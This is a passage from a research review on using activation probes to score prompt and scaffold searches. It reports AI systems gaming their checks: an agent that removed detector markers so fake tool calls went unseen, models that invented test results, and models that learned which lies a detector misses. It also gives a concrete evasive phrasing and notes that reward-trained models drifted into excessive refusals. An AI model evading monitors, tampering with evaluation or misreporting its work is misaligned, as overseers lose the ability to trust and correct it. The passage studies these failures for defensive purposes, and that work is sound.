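Kowalski and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on what models can do, because they neither trained the models nor searched for better wording. The effect depended on phrasing. "Ignore" suppressed concepts better than "don't think about" in Claude, and "intensely" backfired in one Mistral model. Lindsey found that indirect prompts can also work. Promising a reward for thinking about a word had nearly the same effect as telling the model to think about it, while a remark such as "I often think about" the word had much less. A proposer that tried dozens of phrasings on one model would probably find stronger control than the benchmark did.

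How much this matters depends on whether an instruction can hide an agent's lies as well as it hid bread, or no better than it hid Baldelli and colleagues' false sentences. The invented customer-service agent started with a task success of 0.70 and 40% of its runs flagged, for a combined score of 0.50 at λ = 0.5. Suppose every flag marks a real lie, and an instruction hides lies as well as "do not think about" hid bread in the worst case, where the probes still caught 21%. The flagged share would fall to about 8% and the score would rise to 0.66, higher than the 0.61 of the prompt that made the agent more honest. If lies behave like the false sentences, the same instruction would not improve the score and the search would drop it.

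An instruction that works in one conversation might also work in others. The same few words, "Do not think about", kept readings near their normal level across 50 sentences and ten concepts. But the false-sentence results give little reason to expect this instruction to work on content the agent needs.

Kowalski and colleagues note that a monitor reading the transcript would immediately catch an open instruction to hide thoughts. A search could find a less obvious instruction, because new material can push a concept out of a readout. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet read a list of eight animals followed by eight colours. After just one colour, colour words dominated the J-lens and most of the animals had disappeared. An instruction to concentrate on a customer's feelings might displace signs of deception in the same way, while looking like an instruction to provide good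 service. We don't know whether this would work on an agent's lies, because the experiment used lists of words and the model no longer needed the animals.

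## Experiments that trained a model's weights against a readout

Training, unlike prompting, can change the activations that a given sentence produces, and each of its many small steps can affect every input.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two effects of training against a readout. Suppose a model writes a text y with probability P(y), and the readout gives y the score r(y). Training that lowers the average score follows the gradient

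∇(average score) = average of r(y)·∇log P(y) + average of ∇r(y),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. The first term makes high-scoring texts rarer. The second lowers the score of a given text by moving its activations. A developer can drop the second term by using the score only as a reward, a number that training treats as fixed. Frozen-model search has no counterpart to the second term.

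Fel and colleagues studied how a representation moved during training in an image classifier that distinguished land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the classifier could succeed using only the background. They penalised its use of the direction that represented the background. When they kept that direction fixed, the network rebuilt the same information along another one. When they recomputed the direction every 100 steps, some penalties removed the background from the activations. With a standard method for erasing linear information, a newly fitted linear probe at a middle layer reached an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. When a probe stops working after training, the concept may therefore have disappeared, moved or changed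 form.

### The same readout as a gradient and as a reward

In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and the exact value was in a file that the model was told not to open. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that noticed this could earn the full reward honestly. Within ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of runs that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%, and honest solutions fell to zero.

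Fel and colleagues then subtracted a readout's score from the reward. In one version gradients passed through the score, in another the score served only as part of the reward, and in a third a separate frozen model read the transcripts and supplied the score. All three nearly eliminated cheating, and honest solutions reached 96–98%. Replacing the readout with a random direction did not have this effect, and discarding the cheating runs before each update worked in only one of three attempts. Opening the file can be observed directly, so these results don't depend on trusting the readout.

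On a fixed set of transcripts, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cheating and honest cases) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients passed through the probe; guessing would give 0.5. In the other versions, it was 0.87–0.90. A newly fitted probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every version.

Fel and colleagues found the same contrast when the readout measured harmfulness and supplied the whole reward. They used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer tends to refuse harmful requests.

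| Model and training | Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradients through a probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradients through a probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

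The two methods in the table also use different readouts, but that doesn't explain the results in the last column. When Fel and colleagues used the probe itself only as a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86. When they added a gradient through the probe to a method that had worked without one, the AUROC fell to 0.67 on Mistral (a drop of 0.15) and 0.74 on Llama (a drop of 0.10). Each setting had only one run, so the exact figures may not be stable.

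Reward training made the models less harmful, but it also made them refuse more safe requests. Fel and colleagues considered only versions that answered at least 80% of safe prompts, and the Mistral version answered exactly 80%. With much longer training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the readout scored as harmless. Scoring with a frozen copy of the model prevented training from changing the activations behind the score, but the model could still learn to write text that gamed it.

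### When undetected lies earn more than the truth

In the number task, honesty could earn as much reward as cheating. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a harder case, in which undetected lies earn more than the truth. Each of their 65,000 examples contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

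Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe to detect lies, using 5% of the examples, and labeled the rest with it. They scored an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, to imitate human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless the probe flags it. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting preferences, using either GRPO or DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and a reward model scores them. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers and never scores the model's own attempts.

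If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie picked at random is worth on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p,

which is less than the truth is worth whenever p is above one third. Yet a GRPO model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies went on to lie in 93% of its answers. It must have learned which lies the detector would miss. With detectors that caught less than about 70%, GRPO models usually lied more than 85% of the time, while a model trained with a 95% detector lied in 8% of its answers. DPO models stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because they got no feedback on which of their own lies would pass.

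A stronger penalty for departing from the reference model also made the trained model more honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, increasing the penalty reduced the rate of lying towards zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and the answers became formulaic. At the weakest setting, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

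Cundy and Gleave's detector scored written answers by running them through the original model, both when labelling the examples and when testing the result. It never read the trained model's activations, so the evasion they measured came only from wording, which a prompt can also change. Many of the undetected lies still scored much higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

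The number task and the lying task differ in many ways, but their results are consistent with those from the invented pool of 1,000 prompts, where the search picked an evasive prompt because dishonesty added 0.20 to task success. Even a mediocre readout may be enough to favor honesty when honesty scores as well as cheating, but when undetected lies score higher, the readout has to catch nearly all of them.

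### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce Gemma 3 12B's false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first judged whether Gemma had properly corrected or withdrawn those claims. Prasad and colleagues trained probes on the original Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts, then used the probes' scores to reward a copy of Gemma in training. The activations came from the frozen original throughout.

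The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model being more accurate by itself. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text while the model was still writing, which made it more careful afterwards, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.

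Prasad and colleagues also tested selection on a readout with frozen weights. They drew up to 256 corrections of each false statement from the original Gemma and used the probes to pick the best. The success rate kept rising up to 256 corrections, without the decline that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. Selecting with the probes also did nearly 15 percentage points better than selecting by Gemma's own ratings in words. But the draws were independent, and no proposer learned from the scores. Gemini also judged the final results, so a mistake that the probes had learned from Gemini's labels could have gone unnoticed, although Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand.

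### Training that keeps readouts valid

Besides scoring with a frozen copy, another way to protect a readout is to update the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with updated ones. Both read the activations of the model being trained, and gradients pass through both. With a fixed probe, the model soon satisfied the probe completely, but its harmfulness score stayed above 0.40. Harmfulness fell substantially when the probe was updated after every training step. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, updated probes raised honesty from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

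Linear probes fitted from scratch after training worked about as well as on the original models, with AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty. But a developer's existing probe may stop working. The original probe did badly in the gradient rows of the table above, for which Fel and colleagues used the same method. Some of the improved behaviour was odd. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers to harmful requests, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text.

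A gentler approach penalises a model for using a concept, but not for representing it. For example, a system that screens job applications can represent an applicant's gender without penalty as long as its decision doesn't depend on it. Fel and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user wrongly objects to its answer. OLMo 3 7B normally becomes more sycophantic during one stage of its training. With the penalty, it kept that stage's other benefits without becoming more sycophantic. The original readout's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe separated the cases perfectly.

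The conditions that favoured honesty in Cundy and Gleave's experiments also matter in coding. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the research organisation FAR.AI trained models on programming tasks where they could cheat by writing the expected test results into the code. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, some models changed their activations and others wrote justifications that made the cheating look acceptable. Strong penalties for detection and for departing from the original model produced honest models. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) adds that, after training, a new probe fitted to the coding task could still recognise cheating, while new probes for general deception did much worse.

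Adversarial studies make these results less reassuring. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that models can learn to evade some probes from reward alone, but had less success against monitors that took the highest score in an answer or used attention to combine its tokens. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found that learned evasion can extend to monitors not used in training. Both studies deliberately trained models to evade monitors, so they show that evasion is possible but don't show that ordinary training tends to produce it.

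### Whether to train against readouts at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's outputs, because people rely on the tools that examine how it reached those outputs to find out that it is misbehaving.

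Bronson Schoen made the argument more precise in a comment. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check its activations. If training on activations hides the bad behaviour, the developer has nothing deeper to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any such method that seems useful unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation.

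*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) argues for studying this kind of training. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept this for behaviour and forbid it for activations. Some goals may be easier to specify internally, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because someone is watching. Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so a penalty only needs to be harder to evade than the honest solution is to learn. The number task fits this description well. In reply to Schoen, Nanda argues that readouts don't all fail together, and that activation oracles may still work when probes don't.

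Nanda wrote that he didn't know how much harder a probe is to break without gradients, or whether a new probe would work on a model trained against a fixed one. Later experiments are encouraging on both questions, but they used fairly small models and sometimes a single run. He worried more about updating the probe during training, which he expected to make models hard to probe at all. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found no sign of this, but the image classifier's nonlinear code is the kind of outcome he feared.

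Schoen's objection is harder to answer because it depends on whether readouts fail independently. When Fel and colleagues trained against a probe at layer 19, the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards, so an existing probe at another layer would have been a poor independent check, although a newly fitted one would have worked. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from teams at Goodfire, a company whose long-term aim is to use interpretability to guide what models learn. Replication elsewhere would be valuable, though this aim is no reason to dismiss their results.

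*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) bears directly on frozen-model search. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that ordinary language models should almost certainly not be trained against a readout. But he thinks the main objection loses its force if the reward cannot directly alter the representations that the readout examines. He later added that if a system already has one way of deceiving that the readout detects and another that it doesn't, rewards will make the undetected one more common. The system might also reach the undetected one gradually, through plans that partly evade detection.

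### What carries over to frozen-model search

Searching with a frozen model meets Byrnes's condition because the scores cannot change the weights. The damage that Fel and colleagues found when gradients passed through a probe should therefore not carry over, nor should a general skill at evasion that training has built into the weights.

The favourable result for reward-only training applies only partly to prompt search. It came from testing the original probe on fixed transcripts, and a frozen model would pass that test automatically because its activations on those transcripts cannot change. Refitting the probe on the same transcripts would be just as useless. The developer would need examples of honest and dishonest behaviour under the new prompt.

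Cundy and Gleave's result should carry over more fully, because their models evaded the detector by wording alone. A search like GEPA resembles GRPO more than DPO because it runs its own candidates and learns from their scores. It makes far fewer attempts, but a language model shown a few undetected lies could put the successful wording into a prompt in one step. For the invented customer-service agent, that might be an instruction to begin every report with "Initial indications suggest". A developer might well approve this instruction because it looks like ordinary caution.

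Detector accuracy, one of the conditions that favoured honesty, matters both when training weights and when selecting prompts. Another condition, the penalty for departing from the original model, has no exact equivalent in prompt selection. A developer could limit how much a prompt may change, but this would be a weaker safeguard because a short addition can alter behaviour a great deal.

Some of the benefits may not carry over to prompts either. The models that learned not to open the forbidden file also cheated far less at chess puzzles, which they had never trained on. They opened a file containing the solution in at most 0.4% of games, compared with 30% before training. That training changed the models' weights, whereas a prompt written for one task might not have the same effect on another.

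## Reports of prompt and scaffold searches that gamed their score

In the best-documented failures of frozen-model search, the scores came from logs, graders and benchmarks rather than activations. Some searches raised the score without fixing the problem it was meant to measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an unusually clear case because its developers published the code change responsible.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the missing markers

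*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent and keeps its working descendants in an archive. In each round, the search picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The model inside the agent stays frozen. In the main experiment, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds.

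In long conversations, the agents' model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. This score did not measure that fault directly. In one log, the model reported that six database tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why they were so fast, although no test had run. Sakana AI's project page, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, adds that such invented logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code changes as tested.

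Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search of 150 rounds to remove this fault. Their detector relied on markers, strings that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitates the log's tool records will tend to copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text indicates a fake. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for producing no detectable fakes and, if it earned that point, a second for using a tool in every call to Claude.

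Agent 96 averaged 1.67 points. Its ancestors had improved the logging to make fake tool calls easier to detect, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call from the output when the tool had not run. Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the detector looked for with a new log format, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector could no longer find fake tool calls. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the agent had not solved the problem.

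The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents and report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Agent 114 still broke the detector without seeing its code. It may have been trying to cheat, or it may have been tidying the log format and ignored an instruction. The search would reward the change in either case.

Zhang and colleagues count agent 96 as an honest partial solution, and deleting fake records keeps them from misleading later steps. But ordinary code deletes the records after Claude has written them, so Claude may invent results as often as before. A probe on Claude's activations could therefore keep flagging the agent even if its final output had become more reliable.

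This was a single search. The paper documents one agent that removed the markers, while Sakana AI mentions "some cases". The example shows that a scaffold search can disable its own detector within two modifications, but neither source reports how often this happens.

### Keeping the measurement out of the scaffold's reach

An activation readout could fail in the same way. Code has to save the activations from each model call, mark which tokens belong to the agent's answer, and pass them to the probe. If that code is part of the scaffold, an edit can make it skip saving activations from the call in which the agent decides what to tell a customer, or label the important tokens as part of the prompt. An edit that shortens transcripts to save memory could do this by accident. The probe would then give a low score because it never received the activations from the lie, so even a perfect probe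 would fail.

A developer can prevent this kind of tampering by recording activations on the server that runs the model. The scaffold exchanges text with the server, which stores the activations from every call whatever the scaffold's code does. The probe, its threshold and the rule for combining token scores should also be outside the editable code. Zhang and colleagues hid their scoring function, but that was not enough because its input still came from code that the agents could change. They suggest that future systems could include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

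Counting tool calls and markers would also have exposed agent 114. Every real tool call should leave a marker, so a log with many tool calls and no markers means the detector has stopped working. A developer can check a probe the same way, by comparing the number of tokens the server generated with the number the probe scored.

Recording on the server protects the record, but the scaffold still controls what the model does. It can put a misleading sentence in a template or add harmless calls that lower the average readout. If it has network access, it can send the important question to a model on another server. Preventing these evasions requires limiting what the scaffold may do as well as protecting the measurement.

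*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets an agent rewrite the procedure that generates its own modifications. The main experiments kept the evaluation and the choice of parents fixed, and used separate test tasks only for the final comparison. On the test tasks for predicting whether conferences accepted research papers, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71. Part of that gain came from learning the answer format, since the initial agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format. In a preliminary experiment, the search could also change how it chose parents. Making more of the system editable gives the search more ways to change its score without improving the agent.

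### Tampering in other scaffold searches

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looked for similar edits in the published runs of five systems. It defines tampering broadly, as an edit that breaks a requirement on how the system runs, evaluates, selects or records agents, or on what it passes to later rounds. An edit counts regardless of what the model intended or whether the score rose. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, examined the code changes from each round.

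| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Where findings were concentrated | Average findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Running the agent (42%) | Not known |
| AFlow | 18.3% | Evaluation (38%) | 0.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | Recording (30%) | 3.5 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | Evaluation (59%) | 5.2 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | Running the agent (41%) | 1.0 |

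ScientistOne is an automated research system whose agents edit their workspaces instead of a scaffold. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, almost a third of the findings concerned recording, the function that agent 114 changed.

These percentages are probably much higher than the true rate of score gaming. Wang and colleagues used a broad definition and relied on one automated auditor. They checked a sample of its findings by hand but had no verified labels for the real edits. In a test with planted edits, Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If errors are independent, a code change with ten harmless edits has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because each planted harmless edit had the same location and apparent purpose as a tampering one.

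The findings often persisted. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, some that entered in the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent, after 80 to 100 rounds. They can persist even when the agent really improves. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a coding benchmark that its search had not used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Better performance on fresh tasks is therefore weak evidence that a new scaffold's logging is intact.

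Other searches produced gains that disappeared on new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) searched for scaffolds on one part of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and tested the winners on another. The method had produced gains when the search and the test used the same tasks, but on the new tasks success rates changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 percentage points, with no significant improvement. The paper attributes the difference to task-specific shortcuts. Some of it could also be the winner's curse, because the top score in a search is likely to be partly luck even when the scaffold uses no shortcuts.

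However, new tasks don't expose every shortcut. *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that a proposer can give the scaffold a shortcut that still works on held-out tasks. Likewise, a scaffold that exploits a weakness in a probe could keep its low score on new conversations.

### Prompts that describe how they game the score

Searches over prompts have an advantage here because people can read the resulting prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested how useful this is by running both GEPA (the prompt search described earlier) and reinforcement learning in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards.

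| Setting | Task | What the flawed reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint when there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to users with false or speculative beliefs | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptical ones |
| Word Chain | Build a chain of linked words, then criticise it | Concealing weak links from a grader that reads the criticism |

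Biddulph and Carroll checked whether the winning GEPA prompt described the exploit, and whether models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it in their written reasoning. In all three settings, a clear majority of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit, while models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the reward at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

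One GEPA prompt for Targeted Sycophancy explicitly told the model to search its record of earlier conversations for signs of how the user treats advice. The model should explain that the user's belief was a mistake if the user checked advice with professionals, but confirm the belief with technical-sounding terms such as "quantum" if the user acted on advice without review. But models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they were treating users differently based on how trusting they were.

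The comparison somewhat favours GEPA. Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it in writing, so written reasoning was likely to reveal little. The optimised prompt also had to describe the strategy for a model that did not already follow it, whereas the trained model had the strategy in its weights. But this second difference is a real advantage of prompt search, because the proposer has to write down any new behaviour it introduces.

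Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions from the winning prompts, a step they call prompt sanitisation. The flawed reward generally fell, the true reward rose, and exploitation became less frequent. In the sycophancy example, the sanitised prompt kept the advice to explain the lack of scientific evidence and to recommend professional help, but dropped the instruction to sort users by trust. The useful and harmful lessons were in separate sentences, so the language model could delete the harmful ones and keep the rest, whereas nobody can edit a trained model's weights so selectively.

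In two of the three settings, no GEPA prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, so a search over readable prompts may miss some of the strongest exploits. Showing GEPA some examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning partly closed the gap. A reader of the post suggested describing the remaining gap by applying an activation oracle to the average difference in activations between the trained model and the prompted one. Biddulph thought the idea interesting but was unsure how it would work.

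Sanitisation also left in phrases that caused some exploitation. In one version of Hinted MMLU, the hint was a fake grading script. The model copied the script's answer more often when the prompt called it a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script. In the sycophancy setting, a leftover list of technical terms tended to make the model support the user's false beliefs. A careful human reviewer might notice such phrases, but neither contains an explicit instruction to do anything wrong.

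An optimised prompt also may not mention behaviour that predates the search. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often wrote no self-criticism even with the original prompt. GEPA did not have to add an instruction to conceal flaws, so the optimised prompt did not necessarily contain one. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the task's instructions before the search revealed the exploit.

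Less extreme forms of gaming are common in ordinary prompt optimisation. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, optimised prompts for 148 tasks with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. The optimiser TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" and banned words that the original task allowed. Such changes make the check easier to pass but restrict the answer in ways nobody asked for. A language-model judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for such gaming, compared with 37% for the paper's own method, also called PrefPO. The judge also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the difference between the methods is more reliable than either rate.

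PrefPO compares the outputs of two prompts and rewrites the prompt that produced the worse one. Telling it to make minimal changes lowered the flagged share further, to 31%, but also lowered the share of tasks it solved consistently from 82.4% to 75.7%. TextGrad solved 84.5%, but its prompts were on average almost 15 times as long as the originals. A reviewer could understand each of TextGrad's changes, but would have to search through a lot of text to find them.

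### Where reading the winner would fail

Biddulph and Carroll's intuition is that any strategy GEPA learns must appear in the prompt it produces. In a search scored on a readout, the text that lowers the score would also be in the prompt or the code, but it might not look like a strategy.

Their exploits were behaviours that the model had to be told to perform, such as agreeing with trusting users. But if an agent already lies, a prompt can evade a deception probe without mentioning lying. It only needs wording under which the agent's lies receive low scores. The proposer may be unable to explain why this wording works. For example, it might have suggested opening each message with the customer's feelings because that sounded helpful, and the search might have kept the instruction because the probe's score fell. A reviewer would have no reason to object to such an instruction.

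*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which a language-model judge assessed the reasons given for reported defects. A revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored more highly, but precision in identifying defects did not change. Even though the score came from text, someone who read only the new prompt could have mistaken this unintended exploit for a clearer statement of the task. The paper also notes that reviewing a proposed prompt and testing its effects are separate checks, because testing can reveal a performance loss that a language-model reviewer missed.

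Code raises a similar problem. A comment in agent 114's new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which is accurate and sounds like routine maintenance. The change looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the detector needs those markers. Sakana AI says the archive's record of every code change made the problem easy to catch. That record helps, but the reviewers in this case had designed the detector, so they already knew it needed the markers.

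Wang and colleagues' planted edits roughly indicate how well language models can do this reviewing. Claude Opus 5 classified 90.4% of edits correctly when told which lines to judge. When it had to find the tampering itself, it located 84.2% and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless edits. GPT-5.6 Sol located 86.7%, but Gemini 3.7 Flash located only 24.8%. If a final agent contained five tampering edits, about the average number of findings in Hyperagents, and the detections were independent, Claude Opus 5 would almost certainly find at least one but would have only a 42% chance of finding all five. Automated review may therefore be quite good at showing that a scaffold needs attention, but much worse at confirming that a repaired one is clean.

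These figures may also be optimistic for a long search. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the planted edits without trying many versions to see which escaped review. If a developer rejects every candidate that a reviewer flags, the surviving candidates will increasingly include tampering that the reviewer cannot recognise.

Reading the winning prompt also fails when it is gibberish, as it can be after a gradient search. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one from a language-model proposer unless someone trains it to write illegibly. This is a reason to prefer a proposer that writes ordinary language when a search is scored on a readout, even if a gradient search would score higher.

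Because the result is text, a developer can also experiment on it. Biddulph and Carroll shortened their prompts by removing instructions that did not contribute to the reward. A similar test could show whether a winning prompt made the invented customer-service agent more honest or helped it evade the probe. Suppose the starting prompt produced false reports in 40% of runs, and the probe flagged all of them. The winning prompt adds two instructions, and the probe now flags 10% of runs. The developer compares the agent's reports with the company's job records, then deletes each instruction in turn.

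| Prompt | Runs flagged by the probe | Runs with a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 40% | 40% |
| Winning prompt | 10% | 25% |
| Winning prompt without "report failed jobs as failed" | 25% | 40% |
| Winning prompt without "begin with the customer's feelings" | 25% | 25% |

The instruction to report failures reduces false reports by 15 percentage points. The instruction about feelings reduces only the number of flags, so the developer should delete it and keep the other. The flagged share will then rise from 10% to 25%, which makes the score worse but gives an accurate count of the lies. If the search continues with the same probe, it may well add the deleted instruction again or find another with the same effect.

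This test is harder when instructions work only in combination, because deleting them one at a time can miss the effect. It also needs an independent record of what happened. A company can check whether a refund went through, but it has no comparable record of whether a model recognised a safety test.

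## Checking the result with readouts the search never saw

When no independent record can show whether the scoring readout is right, a developer can check it against little except other readouts. In the held-out design, the developer uses some readouts to score candidates during the search and others only to evaluate the winner afterward. A held-out readout must not affect which candidates survive, what feedback the proposer receives, or when the developer stops the search.

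*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that measures of alignment are much more useful for evaluation if developers keep them out of training, but leaves open which to train on and which to hold back. In a prompt search, the choice depends partly on running cost. The scoring readout runs on every candidate, so it must be cheap. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their probes for cyber-attack requests cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers. A held-out readout runs only on the winner, so it can be a slow tool such as an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

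### What agreement between readouts is worth

Suppose each readout's score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, with higher scores for better behaviour. Call the true quality X, the scoring readout's error Z and the held-out readout's error Z′. Let all three be normally distributed, with X independent of the errors and the two errors equal in variance. If the search picks the top scorer from a fixed pool, then on average

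held-out gain = scoring gain × (Var(X) + Cov(Z, Z′)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Without the covariance, this is the winner's curse formula from Gao and colleagues. If X and Z each have a variance of 1, scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of seven draws lies on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner gains 1.91 on the scoring readout.

| Error variance the readouts have in common | Gain on the scoring readout | Gain on the held-out readout | True gain |
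|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Half | 1.91 | 1.43 | 0.96 |
| All | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.96 |

The held-out readout measures the improvement correctly only when its errors are independent of those in the readout used for the search. When the two readouts share all their error, they give the same estimate, which is twice the real improvement.

A developer sees only the two measured gains, and these fit very different situations. Gains of 1.91 and 1.43 could arise in any of these ways:

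| Variance of true quality | Variance of error | Error variance in common | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | None | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 | Half | 0.96 |
| 0 | 2 | Three quarters | 0 |

In the bottom row, the candidates all have the same quality, yet a held-out readout still shows three quarters of the apparent gain. So we can't use agreement between readouts to tell a real change from an error they share.

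Disagreement between the readouts can be more informative than agreement. The fraction in the formula equals the correlation between the two readouts across unselected candidates, which a developer can measure before the search starts. With a correlation of 0.75, selection from a fixed pool would produce a held-out gain of 1.43, whatever the true gain. A held-out gain of 0.3 would mean that the search had moved to candidates on which the readouts agree less than before, as one would expect if the proposer had found a weakness that only the scoring readout has.

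### Where shared errors come from

Two readouts can differ in their training data, the layer they read, the type of classifier, or the whole method, but none of these differences guarantees that their errors will be independent.

**Training data.** Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained ten linear probes for toxic language on Gemma 3 1B, each on its own 500 examples from the same source. The probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. Wehner and Fritz take this as a sign that the probes are less likely to fail together, but it is weak evidence. The correlation between two probes' scores is

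w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose the activations have 100 times as much variance along one direction as along any other. Two probes each put a weight of 0.5 on that direction and their remaining weight of 0.87 on directions of their own. Their cosine similarity is 0.25, but their scores correlate at 0.97. The ten toxicity probes also learned from labels that a single text classifier had assigned to the model's responses, so any kind of response that the classifier consistently misjudged could teach all of them the same mistake.

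Each layer of a model adds to what the earlier layers computed, so neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. When Fel and colleagues trained against a probe at layer 19, existing probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts with enough added code to approach Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, whereas the simplest linear probe averages over all of them.

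| Probe | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
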